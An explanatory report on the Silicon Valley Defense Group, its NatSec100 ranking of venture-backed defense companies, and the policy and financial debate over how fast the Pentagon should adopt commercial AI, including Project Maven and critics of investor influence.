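# The Silicon Valley Defense Group in the Debate over Military AI

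## The group and the tech industry's return to defense work

The Silicon Valley Defense Group (SVDG) is an American nonprofit that connects technology startups and their investors with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Its best-known product is the NatSec100, a ranking of 100 American companies published yearly since 2023. The companies sell something with a military use and have funding from venture capital, which invests in young companies, or private equity, which mostly invests in older ones. People in the industry call such companies defense tech, to distinguish them from the large contractors, such as Lockheed Martin and RTX, that have supplied the military for decades. Much of what they sell is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military customers, as satellites, drones and language models can.

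SVDG wants the Pentagon to buy more of this technology, including AI, and to buy it faster. Arms-control campaigners, scholars of the arms business and many engineers at the AI companies object, for different reasons. The debate has changed since SVDG began because the industry has changed. In 2018, Google gave up a small military AI contract after its staff rebelled. By the spring of 2026, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI on classified systems for any lawful purpose, as Beatrice Nolan reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

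### How SVDG began and what it does

The Silicon Valley Defense Group dates itself to 2015, when Senator John McCain asked leaders in technology and finance to help improve relations between Silicon Valley and the defense market. James Cross, one of the founders, gave a fuller account around 2022 on *Building the Base*, a podcast from Business Executives for National Security. Cross invests for the asset manager Franklin Templeton and had long followed defense companies there. A friend got him a meeting with McCain, who wanted to talk about how the Pentagon needed to work better with Silicon Valley. A few months later Bill Greenwalt, a member of McCain's staff, asked Cross to gather startups and investors for a roundtable. Cross hosted it and decided to write up the discussion as an anonymous white paper. He could not put his employer's name on it, so he made up the "Silicon Valley Defense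 Working Group". Nobody liked the name, and the group later paid a consultant $10,000 and dropped "Working" from it.

For its first four or five years the group was a part-time volunteer effort that mostly answered requests from congressional staff and Pentagon offices. It became a registered nonprofit in 2020. A five-week webinar series during the pandemic, with speakers such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, brought in perhaps $500,000 by Cross's recollection, enough to hire an executive director. Cross said on the podcast that SVDG was "very pro" the traditional defense industry and wanted evolution rather than revolution.

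SVDG lists independence from specific interests among its values, but its founders were investors in the kind of company it promotes. The group's *Emerging Tech Readiness* describes them as venture capitalists who backed defense tech during the post-2001 war on terror.

Much of the Silicon Valley Defense Group's work consists of bringing people together. According to its *Annual Report 2023*, the group held 14 policy dinners that year in cities from San Diego to Washington, with a median of 32 guests, on subjects that included AI, autonomy and China. It also ran roundtables with members of Congress, public webinars, and an Academy for startups that had not yet sold to the military. The Academy taught ten companies at a time, over six months, how the national-security market works, and ended in San Diego with introductions to service members. More recently, the group has added off-the-record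 sessions between its sponsors and serving policymakers, and has hosted a visit by 13 members of Congress, including the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Armed Services Committee.

The group also lobbies publicly through letters. Its *Initiatives* page lists a letter to Congress, cosigned by more than 60 technology companies and investors, supporting the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. In another letter, the group and 44 technology companies urged the Biden White House to choose commercial software over building its own.

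Mike Keating, a former naval officer and management consultant, is the executive director of the Silicon Valley Defense Group, and Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026) names Merritt Ogle as chief operating officer. Keating took over from Jacqueline Tame, a former acting deputy director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Playground Global's *Silicon Valley Defense Group Announces Jacqueline Tame as Acting Executive Director* (2024) records her appointment. When Keating arrived, he told the group that the country suffers "not from an innovation problem, but from an innovation adoption problem". Most of what the group asks for is meant to increase adoption, by which it means buying a technology and putting it into use at scale, as opposed to inventing or testing it.

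### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

The gap McCain wanted to close was fairly recent. Silicon Valley had deep roots in defense work in the 1960s but, as Berkenstock and Chung recount in *The Warfighters Pipeline* (2025), turned sharply toward social media and business software in the 1990s and 2000s. Over the same years, the arms industry shrank to a few firms. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) opens with the event people usually blame for this, a Pentagon dinner in the fall of 1993 for about two dozen contractor executives. It became known as "the Last Supper" because officials told the guests that post-Cold War budgets would not keep all of their companies alive. A wave of mergers followed.

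Cross said on the podcast that the Valley is "not anti-military, it's just non-military," because too few people there ever meet anyone from the armed forces. That may well be true of most of the region, but it does not describe what happened at Google in 2018.

The Pentagon had begun Project Maven the year before to apply AI to video collected by its drones, and Google was a contractor. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to the work in an internal blog post. Many colleagues feared that the military would use the software to single out people for killing, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. This use is now called AI-enabled targeting, in which software proposes or ranks targets and a person approves them. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets with no further human action. Maven was not an autonomous weapon, but the protesters objected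 to helping the military at all.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces the employees' letter, in which they wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". They wanted Google to end the contract and adopt a clear policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The Intercept (2018) reported that nearly a dozen employees resigned and more than 700 academics signed a separate letter.

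Google managers first told staff that the project was worth "only" $9 million. Leaks then showed that senior executives saw it as the start of a contract worth $250 million a year and a way into other defense business. On June 1, 2018, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, which The Intercept (2019) called a major concession to the workers.

The employees got less on their second demand. Google's *AI Principles*, published on June 7, ruled out, among other applications, weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. The word "principal" left room for dispute, because software that labels objects in drone footage has many purposes, and a company could argue for a long time about which is the main one. On the same day, the head of Google's cloud business wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into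 Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018) that Google would not support AI for weaponized systems, but assured customers that it was still doing everything it could within the guidelines for the government and the military. Google had given up one contract and one category of work, but had not ruled out other work for the Pentagon. Maven carried on without Google, with the data-analysis company Palantir as a main supplier, and is now a permanent military system for finding and tracking targets.

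SVDG was three years old at the time and existed to prevent this sort of break. It appears to have made no public statement about the protest, but this is weak evidence of its views, since it had no paid staff until 2020. The oldest paper on its website is *Department of Defense Emerging Technology Strategy*, which Cross presented in May 2019, two months after the Maven contract ran out. The paper's summary does not mention Maven, and it faults the Pentagon rather than the tech industry. Cross calculated that Silicon Valley received nearly 55% of venture funding for dual-use companies in 2018 but only 2.7% of the Pentagon's innovation budgets, and called this an "incomprehensible lack of engagement".

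### What happened in 2025

In February 2025 Google rewrote its principles and removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance from its website. Three broad tenets, the first of them "Bold Innovation", replaced the list of things Google would not do. Google explained the change in its *Responsible AI* post, saying that there was a "global competition taking place for AI leadership", that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should together build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

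Other companies also moved toward defense work in the same months. In June the Army commissioned senior executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, to advise part-time on technology. That month OpenAI won a $200 million Pentagon pilot, and Anthropic released Claude Gov, a version of its model for defense and intelligence agencies. Silicon Valley Defense Group's *2025 NatSec100* (2025) notes that both came too late for that year's ranking. In July the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, more than twenty times the value of the Maven contract that Google had chosen not to renew.

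### Why the industry changed its mind

People in the industry often point to the war in Ukraine to explain the return. Cross thought that Russia's invasion might do for millennials what the September 11 attacks had done for the generation before, and that it was making people in the Valley take warnings about China seriously for the first time. Commercial technology had also reached the battlefield early and worked. In its 2022 article *From Ukraine to RNDF*, SVDG drew the lesson that the Pentagon should have its contracts for new companies ready before it needs them.

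The dates fit this account only in part. Cross (2019), in *Department of Defense Emerging Technology Strategy*, found that venture funding for dual-use companies had already tripled, from around $5 billion to nearly $15 billion, over five years that included the year of the Maven protest. Elke Schwarz, a scholar at Queen Mary University of London who is critical of the trend, reports that venture investment in American defense startups doubled between 2019 and 2022, and the full-scale invasion began only in February 2022. Schwarz and Cross agree on little else, but both place the start of the increase before the war. Some of the increase reflected growth in American venture funding overall, which by Cross's figures rose from about $88 billion in 2017 to $329 billion in 2021.

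Fear of China, or of losing the AI race more generally, is the reason closest to the one Google gave. That fear was also present in 2018, when the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, was already comparing the race to adopt AI with the race for nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Google left Maven anyway. The fear may have grown since then, but it did not keep Google in Maven in 2018, so it cannot by itself explain why the company changed course in 2025.

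Revenue seems to be what drew investors. Cross explained that a venture fund aims to triple its money over ten years, and since some of its companies will fail, it has to look for returns of ten or twenty times on each. Such returns require very large markets, which governments can provide if they buy. The Information's *Defense Tech Grows Up* reports that some funds used to avoid companies such as the weapons maker Anduril out of distaste for war, while others worried that the government was an unreliable customer. The funds in the second group could invest without changing their principles once they saw contracts.

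The same article credits the Trump administration with supplying them, through looser purchasing rules and through wars that used up stocks. This is partly true, but in SVDG's own numbers much of the growth came earlier. Pentagon spending on the companies in the 2025 ranking rose about 2.3-fold between 2023 and 2024, under President Biden. For the companies in the 2026 ranking, federal spending commitments rose 2.5-fold between 2023 and 2025. The two lists differ, and the measures may too, but if the figures are roughly comparable, most of the increase came before Trump took office. The administration's clearer contribution may be making it riskier for companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms. After Anthropic turned down the "any lawful purpose" terms in 2026, the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, and Google can now tell its staff that refusing is a legal and commercial danger.

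These are all reasons for executives and investors, and it is much less clear that the engineers changed their minds. In 2026, Google's management told staff that it "proudly" works with the military, while around a thousand people signed a letter against its new contract. That is a quarter of the 2018 number, but the drop may not mean that opposition has faded. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that layoffs have made workers easier to replace and more cautious. Having learned from Maven, Google also closed many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that employees had used to organize. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, added that many colleagues did not know about the contract because management never announced it to them. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of what employees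 think. It is safer to conclude that employees have lost the power to stop such contracts, and that how many would still like to is unknown.

Defense startups had their best funding year ever in 2025 (Ruitenberg, 2026). The companies in SVDG's 2026 ranking took in nearly $40 billion of investment that year, not counting OpenAI, which ranks twelfth. Ogle told Axios that about 1,200 companies now qualify for consideration, up from around 300 four years earlier. So far, investors have paid for most of this industry, rather than the Pentagon, its main customer. The 100 companies on the list received only 0.5% of the Pentagon's contract obligations, though this figure is best treated as rough because The Information gives the same percentage as a share of the department's whole budget, a much larger sum.

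## The group's case: adopt faster or fall behind China

SVDG thinks this small share is a danger to the country as well as a disappointment for the companies. It argues that commercial companies now make much of the technology that decides wars, and that the United States leads in inventing this technology but is slow to field it. China is quicker, in the group's view, because it does not keep civilian and military innovation apart. SVDG concludes that slow purchasing puts the country at risk even if the Pentagon eventually buys the right things.

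### From inventing to buying

The first step in the Silicon Valley Defense Group's case goes back to McCain. The group's website quotes him as warning that the military would fall further behind unless it adjusted to a world in which commercial firms develop more and more of what it needs. *Unlocking New Sources of Techno-Security Advantage*, which the group wrote after a series of discussions in the fall of 2020, proposed that the Pentagon adjust by becoming a "fast follower" of the commercial market. The Pentagon would decide what it wanted to achieve and then buy what companies had already developed. The group saw no other way to restore a military lead that it believed the country was losing or had already lost.

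In March 2021 SVDG helped run an online forum on military AI with the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), a University of California research institute. According to IGCC's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on National Security* (2021), participants blamed rigid budgets and contracting rules for the "valley of death", the period between a technology showing promise and its use in the field, which can last decades. AI had gone from applied research to commercial products in five years. But Congress expects the Pentagon to project its spending two years ahead, so officials must request money before they know what the software will be able to do. The participants wanted more flexible funds, which Congress would supervise through live dashboards. Scott Swift, a retired admiral who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, said the military could start by no longer punishing people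 whose experiments fail.

The forum gave some cautious advice. It suggested starting with back-office uses, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and writing contracts that specify how to measure whether a company's product works.

By 2025 adoption had become SVDG's main theme. In *Top 100 Venture Capital-Backed Defense Tech Startups* (2025), which accompanies that year's ranking, the group wrote that the Pentagon "lags dangerously behind" in adopting technologies that America leads the world in creating. It warned that investors might stop funding new companies if too few of them succeeded. It also said that while the companies were hiring quickly, the government was losing the contracting officers, program managers and technical evaluators needed to judge and buy their products.

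The ranking was slow to reflect this argument. Its main published criteria were money raised and staff growth, so a company could place well without selling much to the Pentagon. Two companies entered the 2025 top ten on the strength of their commercial businesses. The 2026 formula counts government contracts for the first time, according to *From Recognition to Momentum* (Bocek 2026), a post by an executive at one of the ranked companies. The post also quotes Cross as writing in the 2026 report that newer companies must now show they can "deliver production at volume". That puts some of the burden of adoption on the companies, whereas the earlier papers put nearly all of it on the Pentagon.

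### The 2023 letter

SVDG turned this argument into a funding request in October 2023, when it wrote to the leaders of the appropriations committees in both houses of Congress in support of the Defense Innovation Unit. The letter's more than 60 cosigners included Anduril, Palantir and the venture firm Founders Fund. The House had passed a spending bill with over $1 billion for the unit to set up a "hedge portfolio" of systems from commercial and other nontraditional suppliers, and SVDG asked Congress to keep that money in the final bill. The group also supported provisions to write the unit's powers into law and have the unit report to a more senior official.

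The group cited the unit's record as evidence. In fiscal 2022, the unit more than doubled the number of technologies it handed over for military use, to 17, and took an average of 142 business days to award a prototype agreement. That is over six months, which may be quick for the Pentagon but is a long time for a startup that has to make payroll.

The letter called the money especially important given the "pacing military challenge" from rivals including China, a phrase the Pentagon uses for the competitor against which it measures its own forces. SVDG did not compare the 17 technologies with anything China had fielded. Its evidence supported the claim that the unit could buy things faster than the rest of the Pentagon, but SVDG did not show that this was the kind of speed the contest with China required.

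### "Techno-security"

SVDG describes its goal as a durable "techno-security advantage" for the United States and its allies. The term comes from Tai Ming Cheung, the director of IGCC and a speaker at the 2021 forum, who developed it in his work on the Chinese state. SVDG quotes a definition of techno-security states as "innovation-centered, security-maximizing regimes" that build technology to meet expansive security requirements. These states are driven by "heightened threat perceptions and domestic security coalitions", the latter being powerful groups at home that want to answer the threat with technology.

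Cheung's definition describes how a certain kind of state behaves, without recommending that countries become one. SVDG has made becoming one a goal, and parts of its program would make the United States fit the definition more closely. In its 2020 paper, the group called for public hearings on China's technological advances and their ethical implications, so that Americans would understand "the magnitude of the threat". Such hearings are meant to heighten threat perceptions, whether or not the threat warrants it. The companies, investors and legislators whom the group brings together through its dinners and letters want the military to buy more technology, and it seems fair to call them a "domestic security coalition".

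SVDG could reply that none of this is especially Chinese. As participants in the 2021 forum pointed out, China's policy of civil-military fusion, which joins civilian research and industry to the needs of the military, is an attempt to copy the American system of the Cold War. During the Cold War, the American government, companies and universities worked together on intercontinental missiles, nuclear submarines, reconnaissance satellites and stealth aircraft. SVDG also wants the Pentagon to follow the market, whereas the Chinese government tries to steer it.

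The Silicon Valley Defense Group's own data show a drawback to following the market. The companies on its 2025 list cluster in AI, software, cybersecurity and space. Few work on microelectronics, quantum technology, hypersonic weapons or directed energy, all of which the Pentagon considers critical. The group suggested that venture capital may be poorly suited to technologies that take a long time to develop and require expensive equipment, and it concluded that the country could not build a resilient defense industry on software alone. If the Pentagon only followed the market, it would get whatever venture investors chose to fund, so the "fast follower" of 2020 needs at least some of the government direction that the phrase seemed to rule out.

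### The price of a drone strike

SVDG's main battlefield example comes from Ukraine. Citing the Ukrainian army's 92nd Assault Brigade, the group wrote in 2025 that a $100 million drone unit can carry out 5,000 lethal strikes a year. That works out to $20,000 a strike, an efficiency that SVDG called unmatched by traditional American systems.

The division is correct, but SVDG gave no cost per strike for an armored brigade or an aircraft for comparison. The drones would probably still compare well. If jamming stopped nine strikes out of ten, each successful one would cost $200,000, less than the price of many guided missiles. The example is decent evidence that cheap commercial hardware can kill at low cost, though it comes from a unit with an interest in showing that its drones are a good buy.

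It is poor evidence for much else. Readers cannot tell from it whether the dead were soldiers or civilians, what each strike destroyed, or whether 5,000 strikes changed the course of a battle. It is also hard to apply to a war with China. The drones are mostly small ones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, over a land front and at fairly short range. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, so a war there would require larger and more expensive aircraft. SVDG also mentioned a Ukrainian drone attack deep inside Russia in 2025, but Ukraine had first smuggled those drones into Russia by truck.

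The example also has less to do with AI than SVDG implied. The group went on to predict a revolution in warfare built on cheap autonomous systems. But a cheap drone with a human pilot is not autonomous, and the savings in the brigade's figure may owe little to AI.

### What SVDG asked for in 2025

The 2025 report ends with seven recommendations for the next 12 to 36 months:

- Move the Pentagon's innovation offices from inventing technology to deploying it.
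- Write standard fixed-price contracts for software, with fees that reward performance, and let software companies lead projects in which hardware plays the supporting role.
- Avoid treating a "program of record", a project with its own long-term place in the budget, as a success when nothing reaches the troops.
- Tell companies and investors more clearly what the military needs and how it will buy it.
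- Teach stock analysts and institutional investors to treat defense tech as a normal long-term investment.
- Invest, develop and test jointly with allies.
- Publish scorecards on how well each major purchasing office adopts new technology.

The seven proposals cover purchasing, finance and coordination, but not what the military should let AI do. None includes hiring government buyers, although SVDG had warned that the loss of these buyers could become a "structural failure point". If that warning is right, faster contracts would leave fewer people with less time to check whether each product works, which is often the hardest thing to determine about AI.

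### Is the Pentagon behind China?

Many people outside the group agree that the Pentagon is slow. The Reagan Foundation (2026) gave the country a "D" for defense modernization for the third year in a row, and Senator Kevin Cramer said the grade was deserved even though some new technologies had arrived on time and on budget. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, conceded at the foundation's 2026 summit that the department was "no longer pacing the change of technology" (GovCIO Media, *Pentagon Policy Reforms Boost Innovation Base, Report Finds*, 2026). But the Navy's chief technology officer said at the same event that his department had sharply increased its pace.

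The Pentagon may still be slow, but there are other signs that it is moving. Federal commitments to the companies in the 2026 ranking grew 22% in fiscal 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY '25* (2026). Keating told Axios that even companies that missed the top 100 had technology in use in Ukraine and in Epic Fury, an American military operation.

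The evidence so far compares the Pentagon with Silicon Valley or with its own plans. SVDG's argument needs a comparison with China, because the Pentagon could trail the commercial market by years and still be ahead of the Chinese military. The group offers much less evidence for that comparison. Its claim that China adopts quickly but struggles to invent comes from one unnamed participant in the 2021 forum, and the second half is less plausible now that Chinese companies make some of the world's best AI models. The 2025 report mentions China only in quotations from guests. In the report's main text, SVDG wrote that America's adversaries do not distinguish "defense innovation" from "defense". That describes how a military organizes its own purchasing, and it could be true even of a country whose civilian companies never worked with the army.

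Others cite figures on China's spending. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research center that also argues for faster purchasing, notes that China's defense budget has grown by more than 7% a year. Brian MacCarthy of Booz Allen Ventures, a guest in SVDG's 2025 report, pointed to China's more than 2,500 state-backed investment funds. Neither figure measures how fast China is adopting military AI, because a defense budget also pays for ships, fuel and salaries, and investment funds can lose money. MacCarthy himself said that the only measure of success was technology in use "in the fight, not money raised".

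By that measure the United States looks better than SVDG suggests. American forces have Maven and have used new companies' products in war. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so even its own commanders can know little about how their AI would perform in one.

Manufacturing may be the better reason to worry. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones. If SVDG is right that cheap hardware in large numbers now decides battles, then China's advantage lies in its factories, and better software contracts in Washington would do little to reduce it. Cross's demand for production at volume suggests that the group has started to see the problem this way. The claim that China is ahead in adopting AI remains unproven.

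### Whether talk of a race creates one

SVDG treats the contest as a race. "In this race, the future belongs to the fastest adapter," the group wrote in 2025, adding that the margins for victory were "razor-thin". Critics think this language helps bring about the race it describes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argued this in a 2025 paper on the rhetoric of the AI race.

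Chinese planners read that the Pentagon must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead. They cannot see inside its classified programs, so they assume the worst and speed up their own. American officials notice, take this as proof that they were right, and speed up again. Both sides may field systems with less testing than either would have chosen alone, and anyone who proposes a delay appears to be helping the enemy.

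Nobody has shown how much of the competition this feedback accounts for. China's military was growing long before anyone in Washington spoke of an AI race, and its claim to Taiwan is older still. It would surely have pursued military AI even if Americans had used milder language. But the feedback is plausible, because the two countries watch and imitate each other. China modeled civil-military fusion on the American Cold War system, and now an American group has borrowed its vocabulary from a study of China.

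SVDG's side answers that China is less likely to start a war it expects to lose, and that American restraint would not oblige China to hold back. Nini Hamrick, president of the defense-software company Vannevar Labs, expressed this hope for deterrence in SVDG's 2025 report, writing that new technology could give America an edge and "prevent future military conflict".

This is a good answer to anyone who wants the United States to give up military AI altogether, but a weaker argument for adopting it quickly. A weapon deters only if it works and the other side knows about it. Thousands of drones on an airfield meet both conditions, but planning software on a classified network may meet neither. Deterrence is also compatible with limits that both the United States and China would accept.

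The two governments have begun to discuss such limits. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

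Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The talks are evidence against the idea that China will not discuss limits at all. But an unwritten promise, with no definition of "involved" and no way to check compliance, gives military planners on either side little reason to slow down.

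## Objections to the money behind the boom

Even if the Silicon Valley Defense Group (SVDG) is right that the Pentagon should buy commercial technology faster, it could be unwise to let people who have invested in that technology shape how the Pentagon buys it. Scholars who study the arms business worry about this across the industry and do not single out SVDG. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists even uses the group's rankings as a source of data.

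### Why investors want a different Pentagon

Elke Schwarz starts from how venture funds make money. As Cross explained, a fund needs some of its companies to return ten or twenty times what it invested. A company that sells to the public can look for that growth almost anywhere, but a weapons company sells mainly to the Pentagon, and Congress and the Pentagon's own rules determine how much it can sell. Investors therefore have a reason to influence Congress and the rules as well as improve the product. Budgets grow more easily when legislators feel threatened, and sales come sooner when officials check less. Schwarz calls the result a "holistic shaping of the environment" to suit venture investors.

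Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, made a similar case in a 2024 paper for Brown University's Costs of War project. He argued that the search for quick returns encourages companies to oversell what military AI can do and to rush it into use. González told the Bulletin that the boom resembles the California Gold Rush, except that much of the money at stake belongs to taxpayers. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, doubts that the new suppliers will deliver what they promise. He points out that the United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan but did not win those wars.

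In July 2026 the Bulletin published figures on the political spending of nine AI companies that had recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a sizable stake in a company that did. Their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million a year over a decade. Donations from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2024.

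The lobbying figure is less striking in context. Anthropic and xAI, which both have such awards, did not exist ten years ago, so part of the rise comes from new companies hiring their first lobbyists. The five largest traditional contractors still spend far more on lobbying. The $7.7 million is also small compared with the $5.8 billion that the Pentagon set aside for work with the nine companies in the last fiscal year.

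The appointments are better evidence of influence. Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, cofounded a private equity firm that invests heavily in military contractors. Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, came from Anduril. Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm is putting more than $1 billion into defense tech, sits on a board that advises the Pentagon. None of this proves that an official favored a particular company, but investors clearly have the access that the critics describe.

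It is harder to show that they exaggerate threats. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has written that the country is in a "state of undeclared emergency", and a war scare would be good for Palantir. But Sankar may well believe it, and Palantir was seeking government work long before this was fashionable. A financial motive is a reason to check a claim about China, but it doesn't show that the claim is exaggerated.

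The best answer to González is that when a venture-backed company goes bankrupt, its investors lose most of the money. Traditional contractors develop many of their weapons at public expense, often under contracts that also cover overruns. Venture-backed companies mostly develop products with their investors' money and then sell them at a set price. The Silicon Valley Defense Group reports that 92% of the contracts held by companies in the 2025 ranking were fixed-price. Taxpayers still lose when the Pentagon buys something that does not work, or keeps buying because too many important people own shares in the seller.

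### What the NatSec100 measures

From 2023 to 2025, the NatSec100 used public data to rank companies by total capital raised, recent capital raised and staff growth. SVDG left out valuations (what investors think a company is worth) because it wanted to measure momentum. To qualify, companies had to be private, show some use in national security and pass a check for foreign ownership.

None of these inputs shows whether a product is useful to the military, and one can be misleading. The 2023 list, which OODA Loop's *The Silicon Valley Defense Group "NatSec 100"* reproduces in full, ranks Whoop, which makes a fitness band, 41st. Vannevar Labs, which calls competing with China its top priority, ranks 49th. Whoop had raised $407 million and Vannevar $91 million. Vannevar's president later wrote that the company had spent only $12 million of its venture capital since 2019 and earned $80 million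 in revenue in a single year. A Pentagon buyer should like that thrift, but a company that needs less capital scores lower on two of the three inputs.

The group acknowledged much of this in 2025, writing that the ranking does not measure operational impact, that it misses classified work, and that the aim was "not to declare winners". Government contracts, which the formula has counted since 2026, are a more relevant measure, but they show only that the government bought something.

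The list also makes the sector's growth look steeper than it was. Using SVDG's 2026 data, the Bulletin reports that yearly private investment in the top 100 rose from $230 million in 2016 to $86 billion in 2025. But there was no NatSec100 in 2016, so the series seems to trace the 2026 companies back in time, and those companies made the list partly because they had recently raised a lot of money. Some did not exist in 2016, and companies that raised money then but later failed are missing. Almost any list of recent winners would show a similar climb. The 2.5-fold rise in federal commitments to the 2026 companies has the same weakness, because winning contracts now helps a company get onto the list.

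### The $41.5 billion gap

The Silicon Valley Defense Group's main financial argument in 2025 rested on a $41.5 billion gap between private and federal funding. The companies on its list that year had raised $70.1 billion in private capital and received $28.6 billion in federal awards. Both figures are totals over the companies' whole lives, and the awards come from all federal agencies, not just the Pentagon. The group called the gap "dangerous" and warned that the sector's momentum could collapse unless public money caught up.

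This does not follow, because the two sums are different kinds of money. An award is revenue, most of which goes on wages and materials, while capital is what investors put in and hope to multiply. If awards had matched the $70.1 billion in capital, leaving no gap, the investors might still have lost nearly everything. A company with high profit margins could reward its investors even if the gap stayed wide.

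The subtraction also leaves out all civilian customers. Databricks and Grafana Labs, which sell data and monitoring software mostly to businesses, and Whoop had raised a total of about $4.5 billion by April 2023. All three were also on the 2025 list, so at least $4.5 billion of the $70.1 billion went to companies that never needed Pentagon money to repay their investors. Only 70 of the 100 companies had a federal contract as the main contractor.

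SpaceX, by contrast, makes the gap look smaller. It had raised about $9 billion by 2023 and has probably received much more than that in federal awards, many of them from NASA. If so, the gap for the other 99 companies is wider than $41.5 billion. SVDG is right that most of them get little from the government, but the size of the gap is almost no evidence of how much they should get.

The 2026 totals depend mostly on one company, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Bulletin's figure for investment in 2025 is $86 billion, while The Information gives nearly $40 billion without OpenAI. If both come from the same count, more than half of the year's investment in America's top 100 defense companies went to OpenAI. The company was not on the 2025 list, so anyone who compares the two years without removing it will see a surge in defense investment that comes largely from its addition. PitchBook, a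 financial data company, put venture investment in all of defense tech at $49 billion in 2025, up from $27 billion the year before.

A gap between investment and sales can also mean that investors paid too much. Fortune (2026) reports valuations of $61 billion for Anduril, $12.7 billion for the drone maker Shield AI and $9.25 billion for Saronic, which builds autonomous ships. Anduril's valuation is about 14 times what the federal government committed in fiscal 2025 to all the companies on the 2026 list. Anduril has foreign customers too, but its investors are counting on a much larger military market than exists today. If the market does not grow that much, they will lose money, and it is not obvious why the Pentagon should prevent that.

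SVDG would reply that the Pentagon needs these companies and would be worse off if investors left. That is a fair argument for buying the products that work, but not for matching the capital behind all 100 companies.

Investors can also get their money back without the Pentagon, by selling their shares. In *Where do great defense startups go?*, Pickard (2026) counted 216 companies that had appeared on at least one of the four lists. Of the 116 missing from the latest list, 24 had gone public or found a buyer, and most of the others were still private. Pickard, a venture investor, thinks the market for new share offerings is wide open. But when a company goes public, ordinary shareholders and pension funds take on some of the risk that its military sales never arrive.

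### Half a percent

The 0.5% figure for the 2026 companies' share of the Pentagon's contract obligations comes from a blog quoted by Axios, but it can be roughly checked against other figures. Defense Daily puts all federal commitments to these companies at $4.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) reports that $97 billion was nearly a quarter of what the Army, Navy and Air Force committed to contracts that year, which implies a total of around $400 billion. Even if all $4.3 billion came from the Pentagon, it would be only about 1% of that total.

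SVDG sees such a small share as proof that the Pentagon has not adopted what the market offers. The group complained in 2025 that a handful of companies took most of the contract money while the rest "compete for crumbs". An analysis that Inc. cites found the same pattern in a somewhat different set of companies. Defense tech received 1% of Pentagon contract dollars in 2025, and SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril took 88% of that.

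Critics can cite the industry's small market share to explain its lobbying. An industry that has half a percent of the market, and whose investors expect many times more, has a strong incentive to press for bigger defense budgets. President Trump has promised a budget of $1.5 trillion.

But the number also weakens the critics' case. If venture capital had captured the Pentagon, one would expect it to be getting more of the Pentagon's money. The five largest traditional contractors still receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money each year, according to the Bulletin. So far investors have had more success in changing the Pentagon's rules than in winning its money. New rules take time to affect spending, so the money may follow, but it had not by the end of fiscal 2025.

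### Who pays for and builds the ranking

The Silicon Valley Defense Group (SVDG) calls itself "Independent of specific interests and nonpartisan" in *Our Objective*. Its ranking has close ties to companies with money in the sector. J.P. Morgan has sponsored at least the last three editions, and in late 2025 the bank launched a $1.5 trillion defense investment initiative. SVDG developed the scoring formula with two investment firms, Balyasny Asset Management and Franklin Templeton.

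Cross, SVDG's founder and a board member, is a managing director of Franklin Venture Partners, the Franklin Templeton team that invests in private companies. Franklin Templeton's *Franklin Venture Partners* lists SpaceX, Anduril and Databricks, the top three companies in the 2023 ranking, in the team's portfolio. The portfolio also includes Saronic and OpenAI. Dylan Serrentino-Mullins, an associate on the team, used to oversee the NatSec100 at SVDG and, according to Franklin Templeton's *Dylan Serrentino-Mullins*, is still a research fellow there.

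Sam Gray, a board member and former executive director, is a vice president at the software company Second Front Systems and a venture partner at Franklin Templeton (Silicon Valley Defense Group, *Sam Gray*). Second Front ranked 84th in 2023. The company announced in a press release that it rose to 28th the next year (Second Front Systems, 2024). Gray's biography does not give the dates of these jobs, so they may not have overlapped with either ranking.

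The group also has an Industry Council that advises on its "programming and governance". The group's *Announcing SVDG's Inaugural Industry Council* names members from J.P. Morgan, Microsoft and Lockheed Martin's venture arm. Another member is the president of Overland AI, which makes self-driving military vehicles and was on the 2025 list.

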